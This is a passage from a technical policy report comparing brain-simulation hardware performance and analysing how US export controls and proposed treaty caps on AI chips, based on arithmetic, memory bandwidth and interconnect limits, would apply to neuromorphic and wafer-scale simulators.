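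The comparison with Brian 2 somewhat overstates Loihi 2's advantage. The group also ran the network on its own parallel simulator, STACS, which was faster than Brian 2 at low activity and slower at high activity, but reported no timing for a fast GPU simulator. On the microcircuit, an RTX 4090 running GeNN delivered about 3.5 billion synaptic events per second, over 30 times the combined rate of the twelve Loihi 2 chips. A GPU would probably be faster on a very active fly brain, but the neuromorphic chips may well remain faster on a quiet one, where Loihi 2 ran up to 80 times faster than biological real time.

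### The largest runs

Three recent simulations cover a whole mouse cortex or a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Feng and colleagues ran the latest one and summarise the other two.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scale, 2024 | 86 billion, simple | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | about 32 |
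| Human scale, 2026 | 86 billion, simple | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | none published |

The mouse cortex simulation ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, and covers 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the institutions involved. According to the Allen Institute, the program models each neuron as a branching tree of compartments and tracks the ion flows and voltage in each one. A weaker source, the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports that each simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute.

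Detailed neurons need far more arithmetic than simple ones. The group estimated that its program sustained 7.31 quadrillion operations per second (7.31 petaflops). If that applies to the run that took 32 seconds, each neuron needed about 26 billion operations per simulated second, about 260,000 times as many as a simple neuron. Even so, the program used less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's peak, which GeekWire puts at more than 400 quadrillion operations per second.

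Memory traffic is one plausible reason, since Cremonesi and Schürmann found that it accounts for most of the running time of a detailed rat-cortex model. Another is that each node simulated about 62 neurons, so it had rather little to compute between exchanges.

Zanichelli and colleagues ran the 2024 human-scale simulation at average rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second and reported real-time factors from 65 to 118.8. The lowest factor presumably belongs to the quietest run, in which case spike traffic grew more than fourfold between the quietest and busiest runs while computing time less than doubled. If computing time rises linearly with activity, about three-quarters of it at the lowest rate did not depend on the number of spikes.

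Arithmetic probably explains little of that fixed time. Even at 100 operations per neuron update and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each GPU would perform about 6 trillion operations per simulated second. A modest GPU running at its peak rate would finish them in a second or two, but the fixed part took nearly 50 seconds. Memory access and waiting for other GPUs are likelier causes, though the published figures do not separate them.

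The same run also fitted into less memory than the cost model allows. The GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, or 224 terabytes in total, which is under 5 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses. A network with simple enough synapses can evidently be simulated with less than the "lean" 8 bytes per synapse. The simulated neurons also had far fewer inputs than real ones, averaging 1,000 in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum and brainstem.

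LineShine, the exascale machine in Shenzhen, provides the best evidence on communication at this scale. Feng and colleagues sped up their simulation on it without adding arithmetic capacity. They replaced standard routines, which send every process a lot of data it does not need, with their own scheme for combining messages and sending them ahead of time. This made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast on the same processors. They gained more speed by moving the synapses and their index into the nodes' high-bandwidth memory, and by dividing the neurons among threads so that no two threads write to the same place.

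Unlike the microcircuit, the whole-brain network benefited from more nodes. Increasing the count from 4,608 to 18,432 produced 94 per cent of the ideal fourfold speedup. A network half the size scaled just as well up to 9,216 nodes, but at 18,432 its efficiency fell to 71 per cent because the nodes no longer had enough computing to do while messages were in transit.

This qualifies the earlier results. Message delays dominate when a laboratory spreads a small network thinly across many nodes to make it run faster. With millions of neurons on every node, good software can hide most of the delay, and the speed of the chips matters again. Chip speed still depends mostly on memory, since the run used only about 1 per cent of LineShine's peak. Feng and colleagues give no real-time factor, so their run does not show how close an exascale machine comes to real time.

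### What the 2025 emulation report concludes about hardware

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that mammal-scale simulations are short of memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth because processing power has grown faster than either. Peak arithmetic performance has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

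The measurements support Zanichelli and colleagues on memory capacity, which set the minimum number of nodes for the LineShine run and keeps the larger benchmark networks off the IPUs. Their case for interconnect bandwidth is weaker. They cite a 2014 study for it, but also a later analysis that identifies memory bandwidth and interconnect latency as the bottleneck. The newer results fit latency better. Feng and colleagues' messages were too small to use a link's full speed, so more bandwidth would have helped less than combining the messages did. The time a machine takes to deliver a tiny message is therefore worth checking for anyone who wants faster brain simulations, though manufacturers advertise it much less prominently than bandwidth.

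Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate the hardware needed to simulate different brains, using a simpler model with integrate-and-fire neurons and a more complex one with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. They find that a modern GPU could simulate the brain of a roundworm or a fly, that a mouse brain would probably need a relatively small GPU cluster, and that a human brain would need a cluster on the scale of the largest AI systems.

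These estimates count 16-bit operations per second, which are not the bottleneck according to the report that contains the estimates. Memory and interconnect, according to the same report, could make real simulations slower than the operation counts suggest. The human-scale run of 2024 supports this, since it was at least 65 times slower than real time even with simple neurons. The estimates are therefore better read as a minimum.

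### How researchers check the results

None of these simulations is a validated emulation of a mammal's brain, and the tests they passed are much easier than emulation would be. To count as correct, a run of the microcircuit must reproduce three statistics: how often neurons fire, how irregular their spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons fire together. It does not have to reproduce the behaviour of any particular neuron.

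Senk and colleagues report that replacing all the weights in each group of connections with their average does not change the correlation measures. A machine could therefore pass the test without storing 300 million separate weights. An emulation could not use averages in this way, so benchmark results from machines that regenerate or share synapses are likely to understate the memory an emulation would need.

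The fly simulation did use a real wiring diagram, and the Sandia group compared each neuron's average firing rate with the same neuron's rate in Brian 2. This shows that the chips ran the model almost correctly, not that the model behaves like a fly. (The small differences came mostly from capping the largest weights and from a simplified treatment of the input.)

The checks are even looser at human scale. The 2024 simulation was tuned until its blood-oxygen signals resembled those from a brain scanner. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. A scanner averages over huge numbers of neurons, so very different networks could produce the same signals. Feng and colleagues also derived their wiring from scans and acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and scanner data.

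Most of these runs also left out learning. Feng and colleagues kept all synapses fixed because they judged that there was too little biological evidence to set rules for changing them across a whole brain. Senk and colleagues expect long-term learning to make even the microcircuit slower than the published timings suggest, and say that nobody can yet study such learning in larger models. Speed also matters most for learning, because it happens over hours or days. Simulating one day of activity takes about an hour for the microcircuit at the IPU record speed, but would take more than two months at the best speed of the 2024 human-scale run.

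## Memory and interconnect limits as export-control tests

Brain simulations usually run short of memory or wait for messages before they use up a machine's arithmetic capacity. An export rule based on memory and interconnect might therefore suit simulation hardware better than one based on total processing performance (TPP). The United States has tried several such measures, all aimed at AI chips and supercomputers. They count data that cross the edge of a chip, but many simulation machines are fast because they keep their data on the chip.

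### The link-speed test of 2022

For its first year, 3A090 covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Companies train large models on many GPUs that constantly share results, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumably expected slow links to make a cluster much less useful.

Designers slowed the links between chips without reducing arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed its chips for China around the link-speed limit, according to CSET. Intel cut down the links on a Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 AI processor, according to *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market* in Tom's Hardware. BIS came to believe that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the link-speed limit in October 2023.

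Slower links can add very little time to a training run, because GPUs can compute while data are in transit. If each training step takes 100 milliseconds to compute and the transfers take 60, cutting link speed by a third lengthens the transfers to 90 milliseconds, and the step still takes 100.

From then on the rule measured arithmetic but not data movement, and designers cut arithmetic performance instead. TechNode (2024) reports that Intel planned Chinese versions of Gaudi 3 that performed 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second instead of 1,835 trillion, a 92 per cent reduction. That gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. The chips kept all 128 gigabytes of memory and all 3.7 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 had the same arithmetic rate, with 96 gigabytes of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Built In's *A Guide to How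 America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

Anyone simulating simple spiking neurons would probably have preferred the H20 to the H100. The human-scale network of 10^14 synapses fits in the memory of about 8,300 H20s or 10,000 H100s. The H20s would have a combined TPP of 20 million, an eighth of the H100s'. Updating the network's 86 billion neurons would take the peak arithmetic throughput of only about 60 H20s.

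### The licence letters of 2025

In April 2025 the US government closed this gap for AI chips by writing to individual companies. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, and the controls also applied to AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025).

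Intel told Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence if it reached 1,400 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 for the two combined, according to press accounts relayed by TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) and investingLive. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the dense, cheap memory that manufacturers put on separate dies, including the stacks beside a GPU's processor. The faster memory on the processor's own die is normally SRAM (static random-access memory).

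None of these three limits appears in the August 2026 text of entry 3A090, but legislators have proposed putting them into law. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren as the lead sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in April 2026. The bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, would cover a chip that reached certain arithmetic thresholds or any of the three bandwidth limits. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 uses the same figures and would eventually let BIS change them.

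Because the bill joins its tests with "or", it can cover a chip on memory bandwidth alone, which makes a large difference for simulation hardware. A spiking chip that only adds has a TPP of zero on the strict reading of 3A090. With external memory at 2,000 gigabytes per second, it would still be outside 3A090 but within the bill.

### The review policy of January 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made memory bandwidth one of its tests for a more lenient licence review. Until then, it presumed that it would refuse licences for controlled AI chips bound for China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

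BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 has practically the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, at 141 gigabytes per chip, so about 5,700 H200s could hold the human-scale network.

The January notice defines its terms carefully:

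- DRAM bandwidth includes every connection between the chip and DRAM dies, inside the package or outside it, unless the exporter has already counted the connection as interconnect.
- Interconnect bandwidth includes all the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, but leaves out links to other chips in the same package.

Neither definition covers memory on the processor's own die. They also exclude a separate SRAM die in the same package, because it is not DRAM and its connection does not leave the package. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, the amount of DRAM in the package and peak power, but BIS sets no limits for these.

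The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau also may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States, a condition that a custom brain simulator would have trouble meeting. If a laboratory built one wafer-scale simulator with a TPP of 7,360 and no DRAM, the machine would be far below both technical limits. But if none had been shipped to customers in the United States, this condition would allow no exports to China.

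Bandwidth also helps identify particular products. A 25 per cent US tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. These narrow ranges include the H200 but not the H100.

### Memory stacks and connecting equipment

Since December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security has controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models and supercomputing need this memory's capacity and bandwidth. Entry 3A090.c in the eCFR covers DRAM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres provides 7.3 gigabytes per second per square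 millimetre, while the memory in a phone, at perhaps 60 gigabytes per second from 150 square millimetres, provides 0.4.

The entry excludes memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. It therefore did not stop a Chinese laboratory from buying memory stacks inside the H20, although the laboratory cannot freely buy them separately for a simulator of its own design. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) argues that gaps in US memory policy are helping China catch up.

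Entry 4A003.g covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second each. That limit is low today, since an ordinary 25-gigabit network cable carries about 3 gigabytes per second. But the entry excludes internal links such as backplanes, passive equipment such as cables, and the network controllers inside a computer, and general networking products are covered in a separate part of the list. This leaves mostly special-purpose switching equipment for clusters.

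### Applying the tests to four machines

The table applies each test to one chip of each kind. Intel advertises 16 petabytes per second of total memory bandwidth for Hala Point and 5 terabytes per second between chips, and I divided both figures by its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Cerebras advertises 21 petabytes per second for the memory on its wafer. The on-chip figures for the H100 and SpiNNaker2 are estimates based on the width and clock speed of their local memories.

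| | H100 | Loihi 2 in Hala Point | SpiNNaker2 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | about 1,000 | about 4 | 9 | 300 |
| External DRAM (GB/s) | 3,350 | none for its neurons | tens | none directly attached |
| On-chip memory (GB/s) | about 30,000 | 13,900 | about 700 | 21 million |
| 600 GB/s link test, 2022 | met | not met | not met | not met |
| 3A090.c, separate memory | excluded (inside a processor) | no such memory | no such memory | no such memory |
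| 4A003.g, connecting equipment | special switches, possibly | no, links are internal | no, links are too slow | units joining several wafers, possibly |
| Reported 2025 limits | met | not met | not met | not met |
| January 2026 limits | below both | below both | below both | TPP too high |

The DRAM limits don't cover most of the memory bandwidth in these machines. The WSE-3 can read its on-chip memory over 3,000 times as fast as the January limit allows for DRAM, but it counts as having no DRAM bandwidth. Cerebras's larger systems keep some data in separate memory units, but these connect to the wafer over its external links, so their bandwidth counts as interconnect. SpiNNaker2 is a partial exception because it has external DRAM, though a slow, low-power type.

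In practice, this omission makes little difference for the machines in the table. The WSE-3 is the only one with extreme on-chip bandwidth per chip, and its TPP alone puts it in the strictest category.

On-die memory is also spreading in commercial AI. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a chip for running trained models that relies mainly on SRAM and has no high-bandwidth memory. A test based on DRAM could not restrict such a chip, so its export status would depend mainly on its arithmetic performance. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for China, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version* (2026).

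On-chip memory is less useful for the largest simulations because each chip holds so little. A WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes, so the human-scale network would need about 18,000 wafers. A laboratory simulating a network that large would almost certainly use DRAM, which the bandwidth limits do cover. The lack of limits on on-chip memory bandwidth therefore matters most for small networks running very fast, such as the cortical microcircuit.

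### Bandwidth is not latency

None of these tests measures latency, which can matter more than bandwidth for small packets of spikes. Suppose one link carries 10 gigabytes per second with a delay of 0.1 microseconds, and another carries 1,000 gigabytes per second with a delay of 2 microseconds. A 400-byte packet of spikes takes 0.14 microseconds on the low-bandwidth link and about 2 microseconds on the high-bandwidth link. A 10-gigabyte transfer in AI training takes about 1 second on the low-bandwidth link and 0.01 seconds on the high-bandwidth link. A bandwidth limit set between the two would restrict the link better suited to AI training but not the one better suited to spikes.

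A regulator could instead restrict equipment with very low latency. That would cover network cards for financial trading and much scientific computing, while large AI clusters could often work with higher latency. The test would also be awkward to administer, because latency depends on the length of the cable, the number of switches and the software at both ends. To pass the test, a manufacturer could add a delay that the buyer later removed.

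### Measures that regulators could use instead

A limit on synaptic events per second would at least describe what spiking chips do, but regulators would have to decide which events to count. Loihi 2's advertised peak of 330 billion per second is nearly 40,000 times the rate it reached in the fruit fly simulation. A limit of 100 billion per second, based on peak rates, would cover both Loihi 2 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card whose memory could in theory supply 125 billion 8-byte synapses per second. If every multiply-accumulate counted as an event, the accelerator in an ordinary laptop would exceed that limit many times over.

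Designers could lower their spike and synapse counts without losing much. A graded spike can carry the value of several ordinary spikes in one message, and programmers can merge synapses that join the same two neurons, as the Sandia group did for the fly brain.

Regulators could extend the existing bandwidth limits to on-chip memory. This would cover the WSE-3 and Loihi 2, and probably the Groq chip, but it would also cover ordinary processors, which have fast caches. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each reading 64 bytes per cycle at 5 GHz, reaches about 5,100 gigabytes per second, more than three times the reported DRAM limit of 2025. An exemption for caches would lead to disputes over what counts as a cache. The limits could also miss memristor arrays, which multiply by stored weights without reading them out, so their memory bandwidth could be close to zero however much computation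 they did.

Memory capacity follows the size of a simulated brain more closely than any other measure here. An AI model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 terabytes to run at 16 bits per parameter, and perhaps 16 terabytes to train, not counting intermediate results. The human-scale network needs 800 terabytes. A cap on a machine's total memory would therefore restrict emulation well before it restricted most AI.

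A cap on total memory would also catch a lot of harmless equipment, since 400 database servers with 2 terabytes each have the same total. Limiting the test to on-chip memory would exclude those servers, but some server processors already have more than a gigabyte of cache. A simulator could stay under the cap by regenerating its synapses from random seeds instead of storing them, though an emulation of a scanned brain could not.

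Regulators could time each machine on a standard task to account for memory, links and latency together. NeuroBench, a benchmark suite from a large group of university and industry researchers, is an obvious candidate. It counts plain additions separately from multiply-accumulates, which avoids some of the problems with counting synaptic events, and it also tests complete hardware systems. But its tasks include recognising spoken keywords and predicting a monkey's movements from its brain activity, so a hearing-aid chip could do very well while a machine for simulating a mouse brain might have no advantage.

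The cortical microcircuit would be a more relevant test, but eight of Graphcore's IPUs ran it more slowly than four did, so an exporter could lower a machine's score by selling more hardware. Scores also change with software, as they did for SpiNNaker, so an exporter could get a low score by submitting a poor program. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS already requires independent laboratories to confirm chips' specifications, but that is much easier than finding the fastest program a buyer might later write.

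An end-use rule depends on what the buyer will do with the hardware. It could restrict the training of large AI models while exempting neuroscience on identical machines. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies is a step in this direction, although it still uses TPP to decide how much computing is significant. According to Morrison Foerster, the restriction also binds later holders of the chips, even if they took no part in the original export.

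Claims to an exemption for brain emulation in an end-use rule would be hard to verify, because a laboratory could describe an AI project as brain modelling, and some projects are both. Inspectors would need to see programs and usage records, which many neuroscientists would find intrusive and hospitals with patient data might be unable to provide. Even so, such an exemption would spare emulation more reliably than any of the hardware measures. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so neuroscientists could still request the exemption.

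### A loophole or useful room

People who want to slow AI can reasonably see a loophole in hardware that the control metrics don't measure. Controls encourage developers to move AI work to whatever hardware remains available, and the Gaudi and H20 chips show how quickly designers respond. SpiNNaker2 has arrays for conventional AI, so a machine that looks like neuroscience equipment when exported could run a language model soon afterward.

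The size of the loophole depends on the chip. Matching the TPP of 1,000 H100s would take about 10,000 NorthPole chips, a plausible purchase if IBM made enough of them. It would take 316,000 SpiNNaker2 chips, nine times as many as the Dresden machine has, or 3 million Loihi 2 chips at the dense rate. For now, the concern is persuasive for NorthPole and similar AI chips with a lot of on-chip memory, but weak for chips built mainly to exchange spikes. Adding up TPP over a whole machine would address most of the concern without a limit on bandwidth.

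Others would consider the same gap useful. If emulated brains could make advanced AI less dangerous, a rule that restricts AI training but not simulators has a benefit, even if nobody planned it. On this view, regulators should be slow to add memory limits, because emulation needs memory more than anything else.

The numbers give this argument some support. Suppose a rule held the H100's DRAM bandwidth just below 1,400 gigabytes per second but did not limit its arithmetic. Training would then need about 700 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy, and multiplying large matrices can provide nearly 1,400. Real-time simulation at human scale would also remain feasible, since roughly 10,000 chips would meet both its bandwidth and storage needs. But a simulation at ten times biological speed would need about 100,000 of the slower chips, compared with 43,000 normal H100s. The limit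 would hurt fast emulation, and AI text generation for a few users at a time, more than it would hurt training.

There are two reasons for caution about relying on that room. If emulation needs neuron models more complex than integrate-and-fire, limits on arithmetic will severely restrict it. Research towards emulation might also produce brain-inspired AI before a working emulation, a concern Nick Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In that case, the hardware left free for neuroscience would speed up the technology that the controls were meant to slow.

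I think the case for adding bandwidth limits is weak if the aim is to separate AI training from emulation. Arithmetic separates the two better, at least for simple neurons, because training uses much more of it. Bandwidth limits make more sense for a government that wants to restrict both training and running AI models, which the 2025 letters seem to have achieved.

### Caps in H100-equivalents

Some proposals for an international treaty on AI would cap computing power in "H100-equivalents". The usual conversion divides a machine's peak 16-bit arithmetic speed, or its TPP, by that of an H100. The TPP limit in the November 2026 rule on data centres already works much the same way.

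A cap on a whole machine corrects one fault of the export thresholds by counting many small chips together. For example, it would count every chip in the Dresden SpiNNaker2 machine.

Exporters may have to total the TPP of separate chips more often than the export rule's wording suggests. CSET interprets "integrated circuit" as including several packages on one circuit board. On that reading, twelve Loihi 2 chips on a board would have the same TPP as the hypothetical twelve-die package, and could be controlled if TPP is calculated from Intel's advertised rate. But entry 4A090 implies that each chip is assessed separately, since it refers to boards that contain chips, "any of which" reaches the limits. A company selling boards of small chips should ask BIS before relying on either interpretation.

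A treaty cap on computing performance would not account for memory either. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of about 253,000, an operator could have 16 H100s, with 1.3 terabytes of memory and a combined bandwidth of 54 terabytes per second, or 106 H20s, with 10 terabytes of memory and 424 terabytes per second. For work that depends on memory, including text generation for a few users and most spiking simulation, the H20 cluster could be about eight times as powerful.

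The cap is just as hard to apply to machines with unusual arithmetic. One WSE-3 counts as 13 or 20 H100-equivalents, depending on which estimate of its dense rate is right, so it could fall on either side of the cap. The cap would allow one Hala Point if the advertised rate is used and 41 if the dense rate is used. It would place practically no limit on analog machines like BrainScaleS.

H100-equivalents would also be a misleading measure of what an emulation requires. The human-scale network would count as 10,000 H100-equivalents if a laboratory stored it on H100s and about 1,250 if it used H20s, although both clusters would hold the same synapses. If a treaty allowed each emulation project a fixed number of H100-equivalents, projects would do best to buy chips with as much memory and as little arithmetic capacity as possible. Such chips would also be less useful for training AI, so the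 flaw in the unit might help limit AI training.
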